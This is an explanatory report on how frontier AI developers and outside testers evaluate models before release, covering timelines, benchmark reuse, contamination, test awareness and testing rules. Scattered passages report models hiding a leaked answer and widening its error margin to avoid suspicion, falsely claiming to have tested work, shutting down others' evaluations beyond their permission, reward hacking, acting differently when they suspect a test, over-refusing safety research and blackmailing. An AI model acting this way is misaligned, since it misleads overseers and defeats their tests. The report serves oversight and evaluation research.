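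Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B tests over the judgment of its staff. The newsletter Interconnects was more sympathetic. It estimated that OpenAI had on the order of hundreds of signals to check before release, and pointed out that odd models are common during development and that it is hard to tell exactly what is wrong with one. If every uneasy tester could stop a release, a developer might rarely release anything.

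Testers can turn a vague concern into a new test. Suppose they write 200 messages in which a user states a mistaken opinion, and count how often each version of the model agrees. If the old version agrees 20% of the time and the new one 35%, the difference is about 3.4 standard errors, which would occur by chance less than once in 1,000 times. Engineers could run such a test within a day, but someone would first have to suggest measuring agreement, and OpenAI's testers had not done so.

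OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also promised that problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality could now block a release, even on the basis of staff impressions and even when A/B tests looked good. It planned to give hands-on testing more weight, let some volunteers try certain models before release, and publish the known limitations of even small updates.

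This policy works well with pass marks set in advance, as long as missing any mark delays a model's release but meeting them all doesn't guarantee it.

### How long final testing takes

Developers rarely publish how long their own final tests take. Anthropic continued to train and test Mythos Preview during the 42 days between its first internal release and its system card. More figures are available for outside testers. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collected these figures from public documents with the help of Claude Opus 4.6 and checked some of them by hand. METR (2026) adds a more recent figure for Mythos 5.1. The testers in the table are METR, the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and SecureBio, an organisation that works on biological risks.

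| Model | Released | Tester | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | September 2024 | METR | 6 days |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | METR | 7 days |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | METR | about a week |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | METR | 15 days to 3 weeks |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | UK AISI | less than a week |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks |
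| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | September 2026 | METR | 10 business days |

The median disclosed duration is eight days, with no clear trend. Because the figures cover only disclosed durations, the typical period could be longer or shorter. The figures also mix the time testers had access with the time they spent working. Among the recent models, GPT-5 had the longest documented access period, at four weeks before release. This is about the 20 business days that the European Union's code of practice considers appropriate for most such tests.

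Some tests can't be completed in a week. Apollo Research received a first checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 January 2026, 12 days before the release, and a second one two days later. It expected the experiments it needed to take significant time to develop, and declined to give a formal assessment.

A prepared suite can help outside testers use a short testing period well. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic gave METR the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR could then spend its ten days on a few additional tests, including one of open-ended research. But this meant METR's conclusions rested mainly on information from the company it was assessing.

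### Using models to run and repair the tests

Human time is often scarcer than computing time at the end of training. Anthropic used many hundreds of hours of expert time for its whole alignment assessment of Mythos Preview, and its staff read hundreds or thousands of transcripts. Models produced and screened far more transcripts than the staff read. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used two auditors, a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.8 and Mythos 5 itself, and used Mythos Preview as the judge.

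Anthropic had Mythos 5 audit itself because it had found the model particularly good at imitating ordinary users. It compared the results from the two auditors and found no case in which switching between them would have reversed a significant difference between two models. This is good evidence that the choice of auditor did not decide the rankings. The audit could still have missed problems, because both auditors and the judge were Claude models and may have had the same blind spots.

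Anthropic also asked Mythos Preview to compare a draft of the assessment with internal discussions and look for omissions. The model wrote that the draft was fair, but mistakenly described it as an account of its own alignment. Anthropic found the review broadly reasonable, though slightly more favorable than the model's list of concerns seemed to justify. Staff had to ask the model not to rely on its earlier reviews, because otherwise it tended to produce a very similar one.

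Models can also repair tests. Anthropic's system card gives an example of staff use in which Mythos 5 made a system for agent tests more robust from a single prompt. If a harness fails at hour 16 of a tight schedule, it helps to repair it in minutes instead of hours. But the system card also describes cases in which Claude claimed to have tested its work end to end when it had not, and reported that a new release was healthy without checking enough. An engineer who accepts such a report could lose another 16 hours.

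A simple safeguard is to run the repaired test on an old checkpoint whose scores are already known. If the new scores match the old ones within the usual noise, the repair probably hasn't changed what the test measures. The developer also needs to limit what the repairing model can access, especially if it is the model under test. One version of Mythos Preview had permission to end only one evaluation but shut down everyone's evaluations.

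## How repeated testing weakens a test

If a developer tests 300 checkpoints on the same questions and keeps the data, settings and checkpoint that score best, it has in effect used those questions to build the model. The final score will tend to be too high, even if none of the questions were in the training data. The longer the questions stay in use, the more likely they are to leak or to become too easy for newer models. Repeated use may also make the tests easier for a model to recognise.

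### Choosing by the score

If 20 checkpoints would each answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run, each one's score on a 500-question benchmark would have a standard error of about 2 points. If these errors were independent, the best of the 20 would score 73.8% on average, 3.8 points more than it would on new questions. The overestimate is usually smaller because all the checkpoints answer the same questions, so their errors are correlated. In the earlier paired example, where the difference between two checkpoints had a standard error of 1.3 points, the best of 20 would score about 1.8 points too high.

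The damage can be greater if each result shapes the next model. Suppose a developer tests 99 programs that answer at random on a benchmark of 500 yes-or-no questions, and learns only whether each program got more than half of them right. The developer keeps the answers of the programs that did, reverses the answers of the others, and takes a majority vote of all 99 on every question. The vote will be right on about 64% of the benchmark questions, but on only about 50% of new ones.

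Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how large a test must be to withstand this kind of use. Their system runs a fixed test whenever a programmer submits a new version of a model, and returns a pass or a fail. They start from Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability. It limits the chance that a score from n items differs from the model's true ability by more than ε:

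P(error > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

A developer that accepts a probability δ of a larger error therefore needs

n = ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

For an error of 2 points at 99% confidence, ε is 0.02 and δ is 0.01, so n is about 6,600. (Renggli and colleagues print the formula without the 2 in front of δ, which covers errors in one direction only and gives slightly smaller numbers.)

If the developer plans H tests in advance, any of them can go wrong, so the developer divides the permitted risk δ equally among them, allowing δ/H for each. For 100 tests, n rises to ln(2 × 100/0.01)/0.0008, or about 12,400.

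The calculation changes if the developer sees each result before building the next model. Each test ends in a pass or a fail, so 100 tests can produce 2¹⁰⁰ sequences of results, and each sequence might lead to a different model. Nobody knows beforehand which sequence will occur, so the guarantee has to cover them all. The 100 in the formula becomes 2¹⁰⁰, and n rises to about 93,000.

| Use of the benchmark | Items needed for an error of 2 points | Error guaranteed with 500 items |
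|---|---|---|
| One test | 6,600 | 7 points |
| 100 tests planned in advance | 12,400 | 10 points |
| 100 tests, each result shaping the next model | 93,000 | 27 points |

One extra test with a revealed result adds 866 items to the required benchmark, as many as doubling the number of planned tests. The random programs' vote would still score 52.8% on a benchmark of 12,400 questions, which is more than 2 points too high, but 51.0% on one of 93,000. Using a fresh set of questions for every model would also solve the problem, but 100 sets would contain 1.2 million items.

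Even this is too optimistic in one respect, because developers usually see the whole score. A benchmark with 500 questions has 501 possible scores, so developers can learn far more from a score than from a pass or fail.

In practice, repeated testing weakens a test much less than it could in the worst case. Developers aren't trying to extract the answers, and they make most changes for reasons unrelated to any one benchmark. Successive models also tend to resemble each other, so their scores on the same questions differ less by chance. To compare two versions to within 1 point at 99.99% confidence, a developer who sees the result of each of 32 tests needs about 642,000 items under the general formula. If the versions give different answers on at most 10% of the items, the method of Renggli and colleagues requires only 67,000.

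They tried this on eight successive versions of a program that recognises emotions in messages. The general formula required 44,268 test items, but by using the similarity between versions, they could give the same guarantee with the 5,509 items available. The reduction will be smaller when a language model moves from one training stage to the next, because almost all of its answers may change.

Ai2's held-out tests confirmed most of Olmo 2's gains but not Olmo 3's lead in mathematics. A benchmark may still be useful after years of reuse, but researchers can't tell from its scores alone how much they have inflated.

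### Keeping tests from the developers

The obvious remedy is to withhold the results from the developers. Renggli and colleagues' system has a setting that sends them to an email address the developers cannot read. The developers then cannot adapt their models to the results, so the test set needs only as many items as it would for tests planned in advance.

Another setting reveals each result but replaces the questions as soon as a model passes. Until then, the results can only be all failures, so this setting also needs no more items than planned tests do. A release test can work the same way. If the developer allows up to ten attempts and stops at the first pass, the test needs about 9,500 items, compared with 6,600 for a single attempt. But the developer then has to retire the questions. A bare "fail" also tells engineers little about how to repair the model, and if the testers provide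 any more detail, the engineers can fit the model to it.

Google DeepMind's 2025 model documents for Gemini 2.5 describe two sets of tests. The team that builds the model runs development tests throughout training, while people outside that team run assurance evaluations to inform the release decision. The assurance testers keep their prompts from the developers and share only high-level findings, which prevents the developers from tuning the model to individual prompts. But if the developers retrain and resubmit the model after every bad finding, the assurance evaluations gradually become development tests too.

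Renggli and colleagues give developers the old questions once a set reaches its limit, so the work of writing them isn't wasted. They consider 30,000 to 60,000 new labels for every 32 tests reasonable, since two to four engineers can produce that many in a day at two seconds per label. This suits simple classification, but an agent task may take an expert days to write and check. Few developers could produce 12,400 such tasks, let alone replace them regularly. With 500 tasks, the guarantee is too weak to be much use, so developers have to use a small held-out set as rarely as possible.

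### Test questions in the training data

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) defines a test as contaminated when its tasks, their answers or close variants are in the training data, or when the model can find them during the test, for instance by browsing the web. If a model would otherwise answer 60% of questions correctly but has memorised a tenth of the answers, its score rises to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.6 = 64%.

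A leak during a test can be harder to notice. Anthropic describes a task in which Claude Mythos Preview was not supposed to read certain database records because they contained the answer. While debugging something else, the model wrote a search that was too broad, and the answer appeared in the results. It submitted the leaked number without saying where it came from, and deliberately widened the margin of error so the result would not look suspicious.

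Developers can use canary strings to remove some test questions from the training data. A canary string is a unique piece of text that the creators of a benchmark put in its files so that developers can find and discard any document containing it. Anthropic uses these strings to keep public alignment tests out of training. The method fails if somebody copies, translates or paraphrases a question without including the string.

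OpenAI recommends using private or newly written tasks where possible, and checking whether a model can reproduce details of a task before solving it. A developer can also use new questions to estimate how much the old ones have leaked. If a model scores 80% on 500 old questions and 74% on 500 new ones, the gap is 2.3 standard errors, but the new questions may be harder. The developer can check this with a model whose training ended before anyone published the old questions. If that model does equally well on both sets, a difference in difficulty is unlikely to explain the gap.

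Removing the exact questions from the training data doesn't help if the developer trains on tasks much like them. A model might then learn to behave well only in the situations that an alignment test contains. In its *Alignment Risk Update* of April 2026, Anthropic calls this "Goodharting", after Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target. Anthropic warns that frequently adjusting the training in response to test results can have the same effect, even if the model never sees the test.

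Anthropic says it built no copies or near-copies of its alignment tests for training. It compares its wider method to the usual division into training, validation and test data. The monitors and behavioural audits serve as the test set, which staff don't train against or use to tune repairs. When an audit or monitor reveals a problem, staff write a simple, fixed test that reproduces it and use that test to compare possible repairs. The training data for the repair comes from a source separate from both.

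For example, Claude refused too many requests for help with AI safety research. Anthropic traced this to an imbalance in its safety training data, which made the model refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. It corrected the imbalance without training on any safety research requests, so the lower refusal rate was evidence of a more general improvement. Finding a cause can be slow, and repairs for blackmail by AI agents took several months. Anthropic has deliberately left some behaviour alone, including whistleblowing, because it has not studied the causes well enough.

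Anthropic acknowledges that some information still passes from the audits into training. If staff repair only the problems that an audit finds, later audits with the same scenarios will look better, whether or not the model has improved elsewhere. After staff found reckless behaviour in early use of Mythos Preview, Anthropic added training tasks that penalised that behaviour. It made these tasks different from its tests and did not adjust them in response to test scores.

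Mistakes can also undo the separation between training and testing. In about 8% of the reinforcement learning attempts for Mythos Preview, a technical error let the code that computes the reward see the model's chain of thought. Anthropic normally prevents this so that the reasoning remains useful evidence in later tests. The same error affected two earlier models, and Anthropic doesn't know how much it changed their reasoning. It still rates the overall risk that Mythos Preview overfitted its alignment tests as low. That rating rests mainly on the care taken in training, so its reliability depends on how well Anthropic knows what happened there.

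### Scores at the top of the scale

A benchmark is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores barely distinguish them. On 500 questions, a model that scores 98.5% makes half as many mistakes as one that scores 97%, but in an unpaired comparison the difference is only 1.6 standard errors. Faulty questions make this worse. If 3% of the answer keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a higher score suggests that the model has learned the errors.

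Saturation is a particular problem for tests of dangerous abilities. Failing a fairly easy test is good evidence that a model lacks the ability, provided the model performed as well as it could. Once a model passes, the test can't rule the ability out, but it doesn't show that the model has it either, so the developer has to decide on other grounds.

Anthropic had to decide whether Mythos Preview had crossed its threshold for AI research, which is the ability to compress two years of progress into one. No benchmark score measures this directly. The model's gains were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic attributed them to causes other than research done by AI and concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold. Its evidence included a staff survey and examples of the model falling short of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic was less confident in this conclusion than it had been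 for any earlier model.

Human judgement can also determine the score. OpenAI reports that METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take people roughly 13 hours. After reviewers discounted successes that came from reward hacking, the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

Tests of misconduct can saturate at the bottom of the scale. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran Claude Fable 5.2 on an unfinished benchmark of cheating and found a rate of almost zero in nearly every environment. The few attempts the grader flagged looked like false alarms at first, but a closer reading showed that the model had misdescribed its solutions, claiming to use slightly different numbers from those in its code. A tester who trusted the low score or dismissed the flagged cases as noise would have missed this.

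The usual remedy is to write harder tasks, but scores on the new test can't be plotted as a continuation of the old ones. Developers can also get more use out of existing tasks by requiring a model to pass each one several times in a row. A model that succeeds 98% of the time has an 82% chance of passing the same task ten times in a row, while one that succeeds 99.5% of the time has a 95% chance. This widens the gap between them from 1.5 percentage points to 13, but it measures reliability and doesn't show what either model could do on harder tasks.

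OpenAI also suggests reporting the expected cost of a successful attempt, which can distinguish two models that both solve every task. Before replacing a test on which scores have levelled off, testers should check that they have given the models enough computation. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the token limit on its simulated cyberattacks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising.

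### Models that recognise a test

A model may also recognise that it is in a test and behave differently. Anthropic estimated that Mythos Preview privately considered this possibility in about 29% of transcripts from its main behavioural tests, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. In those transcripts, the awareness appeared in the model's internal activity but not in anything it wrote.

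To measure this, Anthropic removed audit scenarios that openly mentioned testing or monitoring. It then used a tool that translates the model's internal activity into short descriptions. Another model graded these descriptions for signs of awareness of being tested. In one scenario, a user tried to buy weapons-grade uranium. The model refused and wrote only about the dangers of nuclear proliferation, but the tool's output described the exchange as a safety test. The tool is far from exact, and its results agreed only weakly with those of a second method.

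The measured rate of test awareness depends heavily on whether it is counted by turn, by branch or by investigation. Mythos Preview showed awareness, written or unwritten, in 7.6% of individual turns, and another 9.4% were ambiguous. Auditors often go back and try a conversation in several ways, and 28.7% of these branches contained unwritten awareness, which matches the 29% estimate. More than half of the complete investigations contained some, partly because auditors sometimes discussed the test openly at the end. Longer transcripts are more likely to be counted as aware because they have more turns. If each turn independently had an 8% chance of showing awareness, a conversation of four turns would be counted 28% of the time and one of 20 turns 81% of the time.

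The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. This figure and Anthropic's 29% come from different models in different tests, so they don't show that awareness more than tripled between April and December. Anthropic's figure also covers only awareness that the model didn't write down, in scenarios chosen to exclude open references to testing.

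In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) points out that Anthropic's own figure for Mythos 5.2 is 43% of audit transcripts. This figure uses a stricter definition, counting only transcripts in which evaluation awareness shaped a substantive choice. On the same measure, Opus 5 scored 32%, Mythos 5.1 35% and Opus 5.5 36%, so this comparison is better evidence of a recent increase than the jump from 29% to 96%. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) also conclude from AISI's tests that many of the properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected.

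Developers most need to know how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, and cheema objects that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 gives little or no estimate of this. Anthropic repeated its audits of an early version of Mythos Preview while suppressing the internal activity associated with this awareness. The model cooperated somewhat more with misuse and harmful instructions, but the effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation were limited. Even with the suppression, it misbehaved less than two older models did without it. These results are reassuring only if the method suppresses most of the awareness, and Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would reliably expose misconduct that depends on the model believing a situation is real.

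When peralice told Fable 5.2 in one sentence that an environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, the model's rate of cheating fell from 34% to 7%. The same sentence made little difference to Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. These findings come from a single environment, and peralice calls them very tentative.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations from real use, where an agent comes across a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests, contrary to what one might expect. The gap was largest for the models that most often misstated what the test was about. For instance, a model that treats a test as a measure of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

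In one experiment, telling an agent only that it was being tested had no significant effect. Telling it the test's correct purpose raised its success rate substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the rate. These results may fit with peralice's, because the sentence used in peralice's experiment also hinted at the purpose by mentioning agent behaviour. Counting how often a model suspects a test is therefore of limited use unless testers also record what the model believes they are testing for.

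### Tests built from real use

The most direct way to make a test realistic is to build it from real conversations. TechNews' *OpenAI「部署模擬」以真實對話模擬實際上線環境，提前找出 AI 風險* (2026) describes deployment simulation, a method OpenAI announced in June 2026. OpenAI samples conversations that people had with its released models and has an unreleased model respond in the same situations. The setting looks natural, so it contains fewer cues that could lead the new model to recognise a test and behave better than usual.

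Anthropic's measurements suggest that models suspect a test much less often in real conversations. In 465 transcripts of staff using Mythos Preview for programming, Anthropic found signs that the model was aware of being tested in only seven of about 2,700 turns, or 0.3%, compared with 7.6% in its audits. Part of this difference may be due to stakes, which are seldom as high in ordinary programming as in an audit. Anthropic notes that a model might suspect a test more often in higher-stakes real situations.

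Old conversations have other limits as a test. They record what people asked of an earlier model, and people will use a more capable one for different work. If the new model takes an action that the old one didn't, the recorded replies from users and tools no longer fit, and a simulator has to generate new ones. The simulated replies may contain signs that the conversation is a test. Developers also have to keep the chosen conversations out of the training data, because training on them would weaken the test.

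Rare and extreme situations are the hardest to cover this way, because the records contain few or none of them. Anthropic relies mainly on monitored staff use to see how a model behaves in realistic situations, and on invented audits for more extreme ones. Yet Mythos Preview's unwritten awareness was particularly common in some of these audits, such as those involving threats to shut the model down or high-stakes work with little supervision. Real tools probably make such audits more convincing, but Anthropic has not measured by how much.

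## Rules on when a model must be tested

Testing takes time and expert attention, and a developer in a hurry can usually find a reason to put it off. Companies and governments have therefore written rules on when models must be tested. Some rules tie the next test to growth in training compute, some to the calendar, and others to an event, usually when staff start using a model or when the company releases it.

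Any of these triggers can miss a change in the model or catch it late. Suppose reinforcement learning adds 20% to the compute of the invented run and doubles the model's success rate at cyberattacks. A rule that requires a test whenever compute has quadrupled would not apply. A test every three months would find the change, but perhaps twelve weeks late. A test at release might come after staff had used the model for months.

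### The first intervals and their safety margins

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, OpenAI a first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. These first company frameworks measured growth in effective compute, which counts better training methods as if they were extra computing. A run that uses twice as many operations as the last one, with methods twice as efficient, counts as a fourfold increase. The last column of the table applies each compute interval to the invented 90-day run, counting from the end of day 1 and assuming the training methods stay the same.

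| Framework | Growth in effective compute | Other trigger | Tests on the invented run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | 4 times | Every three months | Days 4, 16 and 64 |
| OpenAI, 2023 | More than 2 times | A major algorithmic breakthrough | Days 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | 6 times | Every three months of fine-tuning progress | Days 6 and 36 |

Anthropic lengthened its three months to six in October 2024.

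Periodic testing is only safe if each test gives warning early enough to cover the gap before the next one. Anthropic therefore aimed for a sixfold safety margin, meaning that its tests should trigger a warning when a model was only as capable as it would be with a sixth of the effective compute at which it would become dangerous.

Suppose a model would become dangerous on day 60 of a run. With a sixfold margin, it reaches the alarm level on day 10. In the worst case, engineers test it just before day 10, get no alarm, and test it again when compute has quadrupled, just before day 40. They then have 20 days to finish the tests, read the results and stop the run. If this takes 30 days, the model passes the danger level ten days before they act. The margin therefore has to satisfy

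safety margin ≥ test interval × growth in compute until the developer acts

In this example, 6 = 4 × 1.5, so compute may grow by no more than half during the tests. An interval of 2 would leave 40 days for testing, and an interval of 6 would leave none. Google DeepMind promised an adequate margin in 2024 but gave no number.

Other things also use up the margin. If someone later finds a harness that improves the model as much as 50% more compute would, the 20 days are lost. Checkpoints taken while the learning rate is high also tend to score too low, which delays the alarm. And a margin expressed in compute relies on a forecast of how a particular dangerous ability grows with compute, and such forecasts often fail.

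### What the companies require now

The compute interval has disappeared from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025). OpenAI explains there that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities without as much training as before, which makes compute a poor guide to when a test is due. The main trigger is now deployment. OpenAI must test:

- every frontier model it plans to release
- any agent that substantially extends what AI systems can do, even if only staff will use it
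- an existing model whose conditions of use change significantly, for instance because customers can now fine-tune it
- a small update or a smaller copy of a model that turns out to be unexpectedly capable

If OpenAI's forecasts and threat models suggest that a model still in development could pose a severe risk before release, OpenAI selects a checkpoint to test. This leaves the timing to OpenAI's judgement, and forecasts are most likely to miss an ability that nobody expected.

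The framework has two levels of dangerous ability. A model at the High level needs strong safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework after its model Astra came close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had become its first model to reach that level. By OpenAI's own standard, first testing such a model just before release would be too late.

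OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the company's precautions into three stages. During research, OpenAI relies on sandboxes to contain the model. It adds alignment tests and close monitoring at internal deployment, and protection against misuse at release.

Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026. Firstpost, an Indian news outlet, reported that the company had dropped its commitment to pause training or delay a release when a model's development outpaced its safety measures. The new policy relies heavily on public risk reports, due every three to six months. Anthropic would therefore still disclose an alarming test result, but it is no longer committed in advance to pausing training or delaying a release in response.

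In February 2025, Google DeepMind dropped its fixed testing intervals. It committed instead to testing its most powerful models regularly and setting an alert threshold to warn staff if a model might reach a critical level before the next round of tests. This approach keeps a safety margin but lets the interval between tests vary. In September 2025, the company extended its safety reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that are highly capable at AI research.

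### Cheap tests first, expert tests later

OpenAI releases models too often to run its slowest tests on each one, so its framework has two tiers. Every covered model first goes through Scalable Evaluations, which are automated tests with indicative thresholds. These thresholds are scores that OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that a model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. The tests are meant to bring out everything the model can do, so OpenAI uses the model's most capable settings, the best available tools and, where necessary, a version that rarely refuses requests.

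The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders. It can conclude that the model has reached the level and recommend safeguards, conclude that it hasn't, or ask for a Deep Dive, a second tier of testing that may include attacks by human experts, laboratory studies and assessments by outside organisations. OpenAI also uses occasional Deep Dives to check that the automated tests are still a good guide. The group weighs other evidence besides the scores, such as how reliable the test is, so a score above the indicative threshold doesn't by itself mean the model has reached the level. OpenAI's leadership makes the final decision.

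Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by an industry body of leading AI developers, describes a similar escalation in three steps. For biological weapons, it might work like this:

1. A relative assessment compares the new model's scores on biology benchmarks with those of an older model that the developer judged safe. If the new model is consistently weaker, the developer can stop there.
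2. A bottleneck assessment tests for a specific skill that experts believe holds would-be attackers back, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory procedures.
3. A threat simulation has novices attempt a harmless imitation of the main steps of an attack, some with the model and some without it, and measures how much the model helps.

The relative assessment works well in an automated suite, but it is least useful to companies with the most capable models. A model that outperforms all its predecessors can't be cleared by comparison with them, so its developer has to move on to the slower steps.

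The threshold for the first tier matters a great deal, because experts never study a model that the automated tests fail to flag. Suppose a developer makes 20 updates a year, one of which is dangerous, and an expert study takes three weeks. Studying every update would take 60 weeks. With a low threshold, the automated tests might flag four of the 19 harmless updates and have a 95% chance of flagging the dangerous one, which makes about five studies and 15 weeks of work. With a higher threshold, they might flag only one harmless update but have just a 70% chance of flagging the dangerous one. This would save another ten weeks but raise the chance of missing the dangerous update from 5% to 30%. For a threat as severe as a biological weapon, the lower threshold is clearly better.

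Automated tests can also determine when to start testing a model for dangerous abilities. UK AISI suggests doing so when a model beats the previous best on general benchmarks, either during training or after release. Engineers already run such benchmarks on checkpoints to watch for faults, so this trigger would require almost no extra work. It would also respond to gains from reinforcement learning, which can be missed when tests are scheduled by the amount of compute used. UK AISI also suggests testing after major changes to a released system, such as a new web search tool, and after outside developments that let users get more out of an existing model.

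### European and Californian law

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10²⁵ operations. The invented run, which uses 4.8 × 10²⁵ operations in total, would exceed that threshold on day 19. The Act requires developers of such models to assess and reduce the risks. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply, and developers that don't sign it must show in some other way that they do.

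The Code's safety chapter also has two tiers. Throughout a model's life, including training, signatories run lighter tests, such as automated ones, at trigger points they define themselves. These can be based on factors such as time, training compute or the stage of development. Before a model goes on the European market, signatories have to complete a full assessment of its risks and report the results.

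OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes how the company plans to meet these requirements. OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the report on its most capable models. It won't consider an update necessary if the model's abilities haven't materially changed, if a more capable model is less than a month from release, or if the model is about as safe as one it has already assessed. As examples of what could trigger the lighter tests, the document gives the release of an updated model and any reason to believe that a model's risks have materially changed, neither of which is a fixed point during training. Because OpenAI says only that it "may from time to time" run these tests, an outsider would struggle to show that it had missed one.

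The Code also requires signatories to give outside evaluators appropriate access, information and time. It suggests 20 business days, the figure miclchen quotes, but is vague about access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access. For a minor update, evaluators may only need to send the model questions and read its answers. For a large jump in ability, they should also see some of its internal workings, such as the probabilities it gives to tokens, and receive substantial information about it. When a decision to deploy depends on the tests, they may need full access, including the ability to fine-tune the model. These levels are the researchers' interpretation and have no legal force.

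The European Commission has been able to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, and can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. The Code is not binding, so the Commission would have to show a breach of the Act. Little is publicly known about how it has used these powers, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether developers follow the testing schedule.

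California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, about twice as many as the invented run uses. Its main rules apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a safety framework and, before or when they deploy a new model, a report summarising their assessments of catastrophic risk. They must also send the state summaries of the risks from internal use, by default every three months. The law sets deadlines for these reports but lets the developer choose which tests to run and when. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws of this kind but argues that AI is now advancing too fast for transparency alone to be enough.

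### Whether a final test comes too late

Most of these rules still centre on release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that this is the wrong approach for powerful AI. Staff could misuse an unreleased model, the model could cause harm while staff are using it, and a thief could steal its weights. METR agrees that tests before release prevent many harms, but wants developers to forecast a model's abilities before training and test for dangerous abilities earlier.

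Apollo Research adds that, long before release, a misaligned model could run unauthorised copies of itself inside the company or tamper with its successor's training. It also says the risk depends on the company's procedures as much as on the model. An evaluator who receives only a finished checkpoint can't tell whether the company monitors every place where the model runs, or how staff respond to alarms.

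Requiring earlier tests could slow development, expose trade secrets and produce results that don't apply to the finished model. Delay is the weakest objection because the tests can run alongside training, though they still take up staff time. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may lack staff with the experience to set up secure access for outsiders, or that those staff may be busy. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes testers who are also under pressure, from both the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing. Doubling the number of required tests without adding testers might make each test less thorough.

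Confidentiality is a more serious problem, because details of how a company trains its models are among its most valuable secrets. Apollo Research distinguishes information that is valuable only in bulk, such as training data or millions of chains of thought, from secrets that a person could pass on in a sentence, such as an improvement to an algorithm. A company can protect bulk data by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much anyone can copy. To keep evaluators from passing on the shorter secrets, it has to rely mainly on confidentiality agreements, as companies do with financial auditors.

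Apollo Research also proposes starting with less sensitive material. Evaluators could study an old training run, or only the data used between two neighbouring checkpoints that behave very differently. They could also send the developer a fixed test suite to run on its own checkpoints, and the developer would return the transcripts. Apollo believes developers could begin doing this immediately. But the evaluators could not adapt the tests to what they found, and they would have to trust that the developer had tested the right checkpoint.

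An early test can justify more protection, but it can't replace a test of the finished model, because early checkpoints differ from the model that ships. If a checkpoint fails to plan a cyberattack on day 40, the finished model may still succeed. If the checkpoint succeeds, the developer learns about that capability 50 days early. OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, so early testing is at least feasible.

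Earlier testing also has risks, since the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face happened during a test. A rule that requires earlier tests of dangerous abilities also needs to require secure places to run them.

### A fixed wait before internal use

Some proposals would make developers wait before using a new model themselves. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) suggests that a developer first file a checkpoint's fingerprint, or hash, with an auditor. Staff could then use that checkpoint only for safety testing until a set number of days had passed. The wait would start at 10 days and might rise to 90, because problems involving long tasks, memory or large groups of agents take longer to find.

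The rule would apply to a family of models once any of its checkpoints was substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. Models below a certain level of ability would be exempt. In an emergency, the auditor could release one named checkpoint early to deal with a specific incident. The rule-setting body would then have to confirm or revoke the decision.

Training could continue during the wait. annawang decided against blocking it, partly because developers would then submit fewer checkpoints for testing. Blocking it would also let improvements in methods build up, so the next model might make a larger jump. If a developer submitted a checkpoint every five days under a 10-day wait, staff could always use one that was 10 to 15 days old. A 10-day wait would be a modest burden, but a 90-day wait would be a considerable one because staff would be working with a model at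 least three months behind the newest.

The proposal addresses the problem of testing one checkpoint and using another by making every checkpoint complete its own wait. But if testers find a fault on day 9 and engineers repair it, the repaired model has a new hash and the wait begins again, so a developer might prefer to use the faulty version on day 10. annawang mentions counting the time from an earlier checkpoint that is "sufficiently similar", but somebody would have to decide what counts as similar.

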